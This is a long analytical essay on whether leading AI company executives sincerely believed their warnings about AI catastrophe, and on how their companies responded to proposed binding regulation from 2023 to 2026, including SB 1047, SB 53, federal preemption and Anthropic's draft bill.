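The wish to forestall stricter laws is a particularly weak explanation for the later signatures. In the earlier example, a law would cost a firm 100 and an easy pledge would cost it 1. Once the seven leading developers had signed, one more signature might lower the chance of a law by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would save the firm 0.1, less than the cost of the pledge. But if refusing the White House carried a 5% risk of losing a contract or an official decision worth 40 to the firm, signing would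 save it 2 on average, so it would sign even if it had no hope of influencing the law.

This explanation fits Palantir, Scale AI and Nvidia best, because each depended heavily on government decisions. It may also apply to companies whose largest competitors had already signed. The evidence for it is circumstantial, and the companies that stayed out suffered no known penalty. A list of the companies the White House approached, including any that declined, would allow a much better test, but none is public.

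## Did the executives believe their warnings?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis probably believed that AI could be catastrophic, because they or their co-founders had said so years before their companies sold chatbots. They could still have had commercial reasons for repeating the warning to governments in 2023. Most of the evidence for doubt concerns OpenAI, whose former directors and employees have said, often under oath, that the company put speed ahead of safety.

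### Warnings from before ChatGPT

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In a blog post that year, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, read the line back to him, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Altman argued in the post that such a machine might wipe people out without hating them, in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people need.

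In a second post he asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of such machines, which he thought would take a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network. He wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible.

These posts make it hard to argue that OpenAI came up with its request for regulation in order to protect ChatGPT. They also suggest that Altman wasn't just being polite when he welcomed Senator Graham's idea of a regulatory agency in 2023, because he had proposed one eight years earlier. But he also wrote that ideal regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. By the end of 2015 he was co-chairman of an AI laboratory, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

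In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a project that would give its technology to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff as a start-up would. He added that the project would obviously support all regulation. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, combines fear of the technology with rivalry and an interest in pay.

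Private messages can mislead too. Musk was known for fearing AI and Altman wanted his support, so Altman may have tailored the 2015 email to him, though he had already made much the same argument in public. When Musk complained years later about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Altman texted that he agreed it felt bad. Altman testified in 2026 that he had only been trying to calm Musk down, according to the Daily Journal.

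Altman could also be flippant about the danger. In an interview at a conference in June 2015, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with others that December, after weeks of discussing their fears about who would control AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had allegedly called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. This account helped Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, but Altman had expressed the same worry about Google in his email.

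Some people who shared the fear disagreed with OpenAI's remedy, which was to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written within days of OpenAI's launch, compared this to posting instructions for a cheap nuclear bomb to every household so that no country could monopolise the weapon. If a badly built AI could destroy everyone, having more builders would increase the danger.

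DeepMind's founders had similar worries. One of them, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The founders got Google to agree to an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014.

Amodei's concern also long predates Anthropic. Altman especially thanked him for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, and in 2016 Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on how AI systems could cause accidents. In late 2020 he and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight, and founded Anthropic the next year. They gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory, but they could also become very rich if the new company succeeded.

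### Who else signed the extinction statement?

The signatories of the May 2023 statement included academics such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, neither of whom had a frontier model to sell. Others in the field shared their fear. In a 2022 survey of experts described in The New Atlantis, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and suffer extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

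If many well-informed people with no stake in the companies believed these warnings, there is less need for a commercial explanation of why three executives believed them too. Professors' beliefs are still not proof of what an executive thinks.

The statement did not commit its signatories to anything. Bengio and Russell had also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have interrupted the companies' work, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not. The three executives could have had good reasons not to sign, such as Altman's objection to a pause of fixed length, but signing the letter would have been much stronger evidence of their fear than signing the statement.

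Altman was also oddly reluctant to talk about extinction at the Senate hearing. After quoting the 2015 post, Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and said he was optimistic about them. Gary Marcus, another witness, then said that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", but he didn't mention extinction.

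Altman did not answer that question the first time, as an entirely candid executive would have. But an executive who was using doom to advertise his product would hardly have passed up the chance to answer it in front of a national audience. Altman may have sincerely believed in the risk but expressed it differently because he thought talk of extinction would sound strange in the Senate. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

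### If it is dangerous, why build it?

The executives' usual answer is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it should be someone careful. Altman made this argument in his email to Musk, and Suleyman later applied a version of it to Inflection. It can explain why someone truly alarmed about AI would still rush to build it, but only under certain conditions.

Suppose a rival is certain to build a very powerful AI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful laboratory would cut the risk to 10% if it got there first, and it has an even chance of doing so. If it joins the race, the risk seems to fall to

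*½ × 10% + ½ × 20% = 15%.*

But an extra competitor makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 18%, and joining still helps. If it adds 7 points, the total is 22%, and the careful laboratory has made the world more dangerous. Joining reduces the risk only if

*chance of being first × safety advantage over the rival > risk added by hurrying.*

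The argument also depends on the rival succeeding anyway. If the rival had only a 70% chance of success when left alone, staying out of the race would carry a 14% risk. If joining guaranteed that somebody would succeed, it would then be a mistake even if nobody hurried.

Nobody can measure these quantities, and anyone who already runs a laboratory has a reason to overrate its safety advantage. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Both groups could have been right, but each also added a competitor.

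Acting on the argument takes money, and raising it can put a company under commercial pressure even if everyone there still believes in the danger. By 2017 OpenAI's founders worried that building AGI would take more than a non-profit could raise from donations, according to a passage from Musk's court filing that OpenAI quotes. Investors expect products and revenue in return, and a company with products has customers to lose. Marcus told the senators that "missions drift". He said OpenAI had once described its goal as free of any need for financial return but was now largely beholden to Microsoft.

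According to the profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT, when OpenAI could have kept building in private, and considered the release a great public service. If people have to adapt to powerful AI, it makes some sense to let them try a weaker version early. The release also made OpenAI one of the best-known companies in the world and led its competitors to move faster.

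### What did Altman and Brockman stand to gain?

Altman told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If so, he lacked the most obvious financial reason to shape the law in the company's favour. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged that answer because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman confirmed in court that he held one through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He maintained that he had no direct stake. His answer to the Senate therefore left out a fact relevant to his motives.

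Altman could also gain from OpenAI's success through other companies. A document that Molo exhibited listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that value was his stake in Helion, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. GeekWire reported that Altman testified he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion and that OpenAI had never received any power from it.

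The holdings are weak evidence about Altman's motives in May 2023. The valuation dates from two and a half years later, and OpenAI didn't make its first agreement with Helion until 2024. Altman also testified that he had given the non-profit $3.75 million at the start and had given early employees equity worth a multiple of that. Someone who wanted only money would probably have taken a founder's share of OpenAI. He may have cared more about influence or fame, which don't require shares.

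Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the White House signing, left more direct evidence that money interested him. In September 2017, during the founders' dispute with Musk over control of OpenAI, he asked in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the notes in her order sending the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

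He was not writing for the public, so there is little reason to doubt that he wanted to be rich. But he could have wanted a billion dollars and also feared what he was building. The notes don't suggest that he thought AI was harmless, and he wrote them nearly six years before the pledges.

### OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, the month of the White House signing, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It promised to give this work, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Keeping this promise would have been good evidence of sincerity, because a company that thought the danger was only a marketing theme would have had little use for such research.

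OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

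Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and the company did not respond to his questions. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. At the time, departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would change the paperwork. Even so, critics appeared to be risking a lot of money, which makes their criticism more credible.

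It is less certain that OpenAI broke the promise as written. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the 20 in the final year. Under the last interpretation, a team that had received very little after ten months was still on schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's supply doubled, the promised amount would fall from 20% of that supply to 10%.

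When the refusals began matters more for judging OpenAI's motives in July 2023. Five of the sources said the team's problems worsened after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. That would suggest OpenAI meant its promise at first and dropped it after a power struggle. But one source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, OpenAI's leaders were refusing to provide them soon after the announcement.

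Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling later ones. That research method was defensible, but it was not the one the company had announced.

Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left that summer, as did John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. These resignations are good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff believed the warnings, and also that a company can employ many sincere people without letting them decide how it spends its money.

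### Testimony from insiders

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, when it dismissed Altman. In September 2024 she told a Senate subcommittee that many people inside the leading companies were entirely serious about human-level AI, though outsiders often took talk of it for science fiction or marketing. She said many of those insiders thought it could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction" (transcript in Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

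Toner had fallen out with Altman and had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, which makes her a good witness to its sincerity. In the same statement, she said that profit and relentless market pressure mainly drove the companies' decisions. She evidently saw no contradiction between that and the sincerity she described. However, she was describing the companies' staff in general, not Altman in particular.

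William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years until February 2024, testified beside her. He credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". He also said that for long periods he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Some of those periods may have come before July 2023, when OpenAI promised to protect unreleased weights from insiders, but if the company took its own warnings seriously, it already had reason to fix such weaknesses.

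The 2026 trial produced more testimony about Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not think he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Molo told the court that Sutskever, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had also testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. Altman said he didn't agree.

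If these witnesses are right, Altman's account of his motives and his assurances to senators deserve less weight. Their testimony doesn't imply that he faked his fear of AI, which he had expressed publicly in 2015, before his statements to the board.

The court did not resolve any of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which gave him his own reasons to expose OpenAI's motives.

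The trial concerned OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a business, and no known exhibit or testimony explains why the company asked for licences in 2023. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes that year's meetings with policymakers as an educational road show and "charm offensive". Anna Makanju, who sat behind Altman at the Senate hearing, largely ran the meetings. "Charm offensive" is the newsletter's own phrase, and it doesn't show whether the executives believed their warnings, because companies try to charm officials either way.

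In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus, who was Altman's fellow witness in 2023, cites books by the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao as further grounds for distrusting Altman. He relies on their reporting about Altman's dismissal, not about the campaign for regulation.

### Belief, strategy or both?

Altman's public emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Marcus calls this an about-face. Altman may have become less afraid, or he may have been just as afraid but judged that a different Congress wanted to hear about competition with China.

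If an internal memo from early 2023 advised Altman to talk about catastrophe so that senators would trust OpenAI to help write the rules, it would show that the company used the warning strategically. Proving that he didn't believe the warning would take other evidence, such as private remarks dismissing the danger to someone he had no reason to impress. Neither kind of evidence is publicly known for any of the executives who signed the extinction statement.

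A company's conduct can also indicate whether its executives believed their warnings, especially if it took an expensive precaution without advertising it. A publicised delay is weaker evidence because it also promotes the product as powerful. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It didn't say so publicly until March 2023, when ChatGPT already dominated the market. Anthropic couldn't have known how large that market would be, so it may not have realised how much it was giving up. Even so, few other decisions from before 2023 fit a company's warnings so well.

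The evidence that an executive believed his own warnings is clearest for Amodei. He worked on the dangers of AI before he had a company, held back a product without being asked, and told the Senate that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. Hassabis and his co-founders also worried early, but he had to work within Google, which opposed a new agency, so his fear is weak evidence of what Google wanted.

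The evidence that Altman believed his warnings early on is as good as it is for anyone, and he asked for regulation before he had a laboratory to protect. The evidence that this belief governed OpenAI's decisions is much weaker. Brockman signed *Governance of superintelligence* with Altman, but Brockman's private notes mostly show that he also thought about money.

The question hardly applies to the other companies. Microsoft's Nadella and Google's Pichai did not sign the extinction statement, Meta's Clegg thought the technology did not yet justify such fears, and Amazon's leaders gave no comparable warning. Fear of catastrophe can't explain why all seven companies signed the July 2023 commitments, since several of their leaders showed little sign of it.

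## What did the same companies do when binding rules were proposed?

In 2024 legislators began proposing binding versions of what the companies had promised or requested in 2023, and most of the companies resisted. Anthropic was usually the exception, though it often asked for milder terms first. By September 2026 OpenAI was again calling for mandatory national rules, but its plan gave the government no power to block a model's release.

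### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate large AI models. A later version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

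OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier models, and that a state law could slow progress and drive engineers out of California. Meta objected most to being liable for what other people did with its open-weight models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to do.

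His reply describes the behavior the forestalling theory predicts, in which a company promises to run tests and then opposes a law requiring them. A company worried about a safety race should have welcomed a law that also bound its rivals. A company hoping to raise rivals' costs should have welcomed it too, at least if it sold access to closed models, because the duty to shut models down would have been hardest on open-weight developers such as Meta. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill anyway, which is evidence against that motive. OpenAI's preference for a federal law is consistent with wanting one predictable rule, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

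In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to act against poor precautions before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. The request to limit enforcement before harm is awkward for Anthropic because a year earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the Senate for a form of such enforcement, a ban on releasing any model that failed its safety tests.

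Amodei defended this strategy in a December 2026 post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in translation. He wrote that every large AI company hated the bill, and that it had almost no chance unless at least one of them became neutral. He said he had drafted alternative versions and tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition, but they still found the amended bill too strict. He also said an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

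This is Amodei's own account, written to answer critics two years later. Still, a company that only wanted to stop the bill could have joined the already strong opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### Altman calls vetting before release "disastrous"

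On 8 May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and told the Commerce Committee that requiring vetting before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). When senators asked about the much milder idea of NIST setting standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had asked for licences in 2023, also testified, and Lima-Strong reports that both men urged a hands-off approach.

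In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models approaching AGI, so he could later reject a rule for every release without contradicting himself. But models were closer to AGI by 2025, so by his earlier reasoning the case for a licence should have become stronger.

The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking European regulation and Biden's executive order. He called even government guidance on best practices "a wolf in sheep's clothing". A company that fits its requests to its audience would ask for a licensing agency in 2023 and light rules in 2025. A company that wanted to forestall strict law would also welcome the second hearing, because it no longer needed to offer anything in exchange. Fear of catastrophe alone wouldn't lead a company to change its request in this way.

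### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. This comes close to explicitly offering voluntary measures in place of binding ones, and it is among the clearest evidence that any of the signatories hoped to forestall binding rules.

House Republicans went further in May, passing a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting a national safety law in their place. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed the Senate to keep the freeze. Amodei publicly opposed it, arguing that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was advancing and that regulators could end up with no active oversight, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He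 proposed a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

A wish for predictability alone doesn't explain support for this form of federal preemption. The freeze would have stopped states from regulating the companies for a decade, with no national law to replace the state ones. That would have been predictable, but only a company that also wanted light rules would prefer it to a national standard.

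Supporters of the freeze reasonably objected to conflicting state laws, because a developer releases one model for the whole country and can't easily train a different one for each state. A common standard would also have solved that problem. President Trump took up the supporters' cause in December 2025 with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

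### Who signed Europe's code of practice?

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, shortly before the AI Act's binding duties for such models took effect. Signing the code gave a company an agreed way to show that it was complying with the Act, and a company that refused had to show this some other way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, though Google complained that the AI Act and the code might slow European AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the AI Act.

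The companies' wish for predictability best explains why they signed. They could no longer prevent the law, and by signing they learned more about what regulators would expect. Google and Microsoft had lobbied against parts of the law in 2022 and 2023, so their signatures don't show that they had come to like it.

Meta's refusal suggests that the small burden of the White House pledges mattered a good deal in its decision to sign them in 2023. Nobody enforced those pledges, and they let Meta keep publishing its model weights, whereas the code it refused was voluntary but attached to a binding law. Meta's political calculation had also changed, because the new American administration was openly hostile to European technology rules.

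### California and New York pass narrower laws

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta said it preferred national rules, but called the law a positive step after the signing.

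Some safety advocates have called the law weak and blamed Anthropic. Amodei replied in his December post that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. He said the bill's author then had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to stay neutral. If this is accurate, a large company obtained a weaker law in exchange for not fighting it, which a company can do without ever opposing the bill in public.

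New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Jack Clark worried at the time that the Act's fines could punish small companies for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

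Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a later Illinois law that also requires independent audits. However, OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 before the California legislature passed it.

The table compares the positions of four companies that signed the July 2023 commitments.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
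|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed |
| Overriding state laws (2025) | Wanted relief for companies that cooperated voluntarily | Opposed the ten-year freeze | Favoured | Favoured |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with complaints | Refused |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked for exemptions, later claimed support | Endorsed before passage | No public endorsement | Preferred federal rules |

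Companies opposed rules most strongly when the rules added new liability, and accepted them most readily when the rules resembled what companies already did. SB 53 mostly wrote into law the safety frameworks that the leading developers had already published. Their support for it is therefore weak evidence of fear, though it is consistent with wanting careless competitors to follow the same practices.

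### Money for candidates

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposed what it considered excessive AI regulation and wanted a single national approach. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It made Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, an early target when he ran for Congress. Meta created its own political committees and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

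In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei's December post described this kind of spending as a way to counter Leading the Future.

Political donations are better evidence of what donors want than testimony is, because they cost money and support a clear side. Brockman's gift is consistent with wanting to prevent strict laws and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's request for licences. However, he gave as an individual, and he may have thought the committee would only prevent badly designed state laws. Anthropic's gift is consistent both with fearing the technology and with wanting to bind its rivals.

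Laws such as SB 53 offer Anthropic little protection from competition, because they apply equally to it and exempt small developers. This weakens the objection that Anthropic was buying rules that would hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar criticism in October 2025, when he accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. Amodei believes that Anthropic's campaigning partly explains why some government departments have treated it as an enemy. If he is right, the company lost considerably more by taking its position than the money it donated.

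### Honest reasons to change position

A company can support regulation in general and still oppose a badly written bill. This is a fair defence of some of the opposition to SB 1047, which went through many versions. Even Anthropic disliked the first ones. The defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had proposed better wording, as Anthropic did.

Competition with China is a weaker explanation. Chinese developers were much stronger by 2025, and witnesses at the May hearing repeatedly warned that the United States could fall behind. But Altman had already raised that danger in 2023, while calling for licensing. Competition would explain his change of position only if he had concluded that the danger of falling behind had grown faster than the risks of the technology.

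The change of administration probably mattered more. An executive who still wanted licences in 2025 would have had little hope of getting them from Trump or Cruz's committee, and some reason to fear annoying both. He might have saved his influence for requests that could succeed. That would explain his silence, but not why he called vetting disastrous.

New evidence could also change an honest person's mind. Most of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 showed that models were becoming more capable, and so closer to the conditions under which Altman had said licences would be needed. But the models of 2023 had spread widely without causing a catastrophe, which might have reassured him.

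A made-up calculation shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose that in 2023 OpenAI seemed equally likely to want a law and to want only to delay one. A company that wanted delay would have a 90% chance of opposing SB 1047. A company that wanted a law might still have a 40% chance of opposing it, because of the drafting. OpenAI's opposition then raises the probability that it wanted delay from 50% to

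*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%.*

That is a real change but not proof. We also cannot simply repeat the calculation for each later case, because several of those cases may share a cause, such as the new administration.

What OpenAI did in 2025 is also imperfect evidence of what it believed in 2023, because the company had changed. By 2025, Sutskever, Leike and others who worried most about safety had left, and the company needed far more capital.

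The companies' arguments should also be distinguished from their motives. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in May 2026, grouped 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture into five categories. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", meaning violations or contentious readings of laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The narratives that most often justified capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

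Altman and Smith used versions of the first and third of these narratives in May 2025, so the study helps show how ordinary their arguments were. It can't show that the arguments were insincere, since a person may believe that a rule would slow innovation. Its counts also depend on what journalists reported and how the researchers defined capture.

### OpenAI and Anthropic ask for binding rules in 2026

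In June 2026 both companies published plans for a federal law. OpenAI wanted CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI's role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The plan would also have overridden state laws on the same risks. In 2023 Altman had supported an agency that could refuse or revoke licences, so OpenAI had returned to supporting mandatory testing, but without giving the government the power to block a model.

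Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework was stricter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* likens it to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, and that state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. This resembles what Amodei had asked the Senate for in 2023. Anthropic's position has changed less in substance than any other company's, although the company settled for much weaker laws in between.

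OpenAI soon moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and wanted them to copy one another's laws until those laws amounted to a national standard. Eight weeks later, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane said OpenAI had not supported some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that safety standards should determine when development slows or stops.

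New evidence explains this reversal better than it explains the others, because OpenAI asked for more regulation as its models became more capable. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four bills. All of them had already passed the legislature, and two mainly put duties on AI auditors and companies that make synthetic DNA. A third would set up a process for approving independent assessors. Only the bill on chatbots for children and teenagers clearly added duties to OpenAI's own products.

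OpenAI also had more reason to expect a federal law, and a company that expects one gains by helping to write it. In July a bipartisan group in the House had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

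### A second set of White House pledges

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

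The accord is firmer than the July 2023 commitments because it provides for outside auditors and the White House has attached dates to it. In early December the six companies agreed to have internal safety teams and external auditors in place by 31 December. Standards for their controls and reviews by their boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient.

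Under the economic model of forestalling, companies promise more as a law becomes more likely, and a law was more likely in 2026 than in 2023. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding. But some signatories had been asking for binding rules for months, so they may have seen the accord as a first step toward them. Refusing the president would also have been at least as awkward as in 2023. As with the earlier pledges, a company could have signed for almost any of these reasons.

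### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

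Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and inspect developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The bill would also override some state laws.

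Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought passing it could forestall stronger regulation later, and that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

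Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal policy team, replied publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length and disputes most of his points.

- On state laws, Cimino said that any override should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the wording. Mowshowitz answered that the draft offered too weak a national standard to justify an override at all.
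- On blocking, Cimino said that courts should guard against abuse of a substantial power, and compared the process to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.
- On the size of the risk, Cimino said that the figures came from California law. Mowshowitz thought they had always been a compromise, and that recent incidents had strengthened the case for lower ones.

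California's law uses these figures to help define which dangers a company must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's draft borrows them to determine when the government may intervene. A high figure does less harm in California's law, because a company can release its model whether or not a danger reaches the figure.

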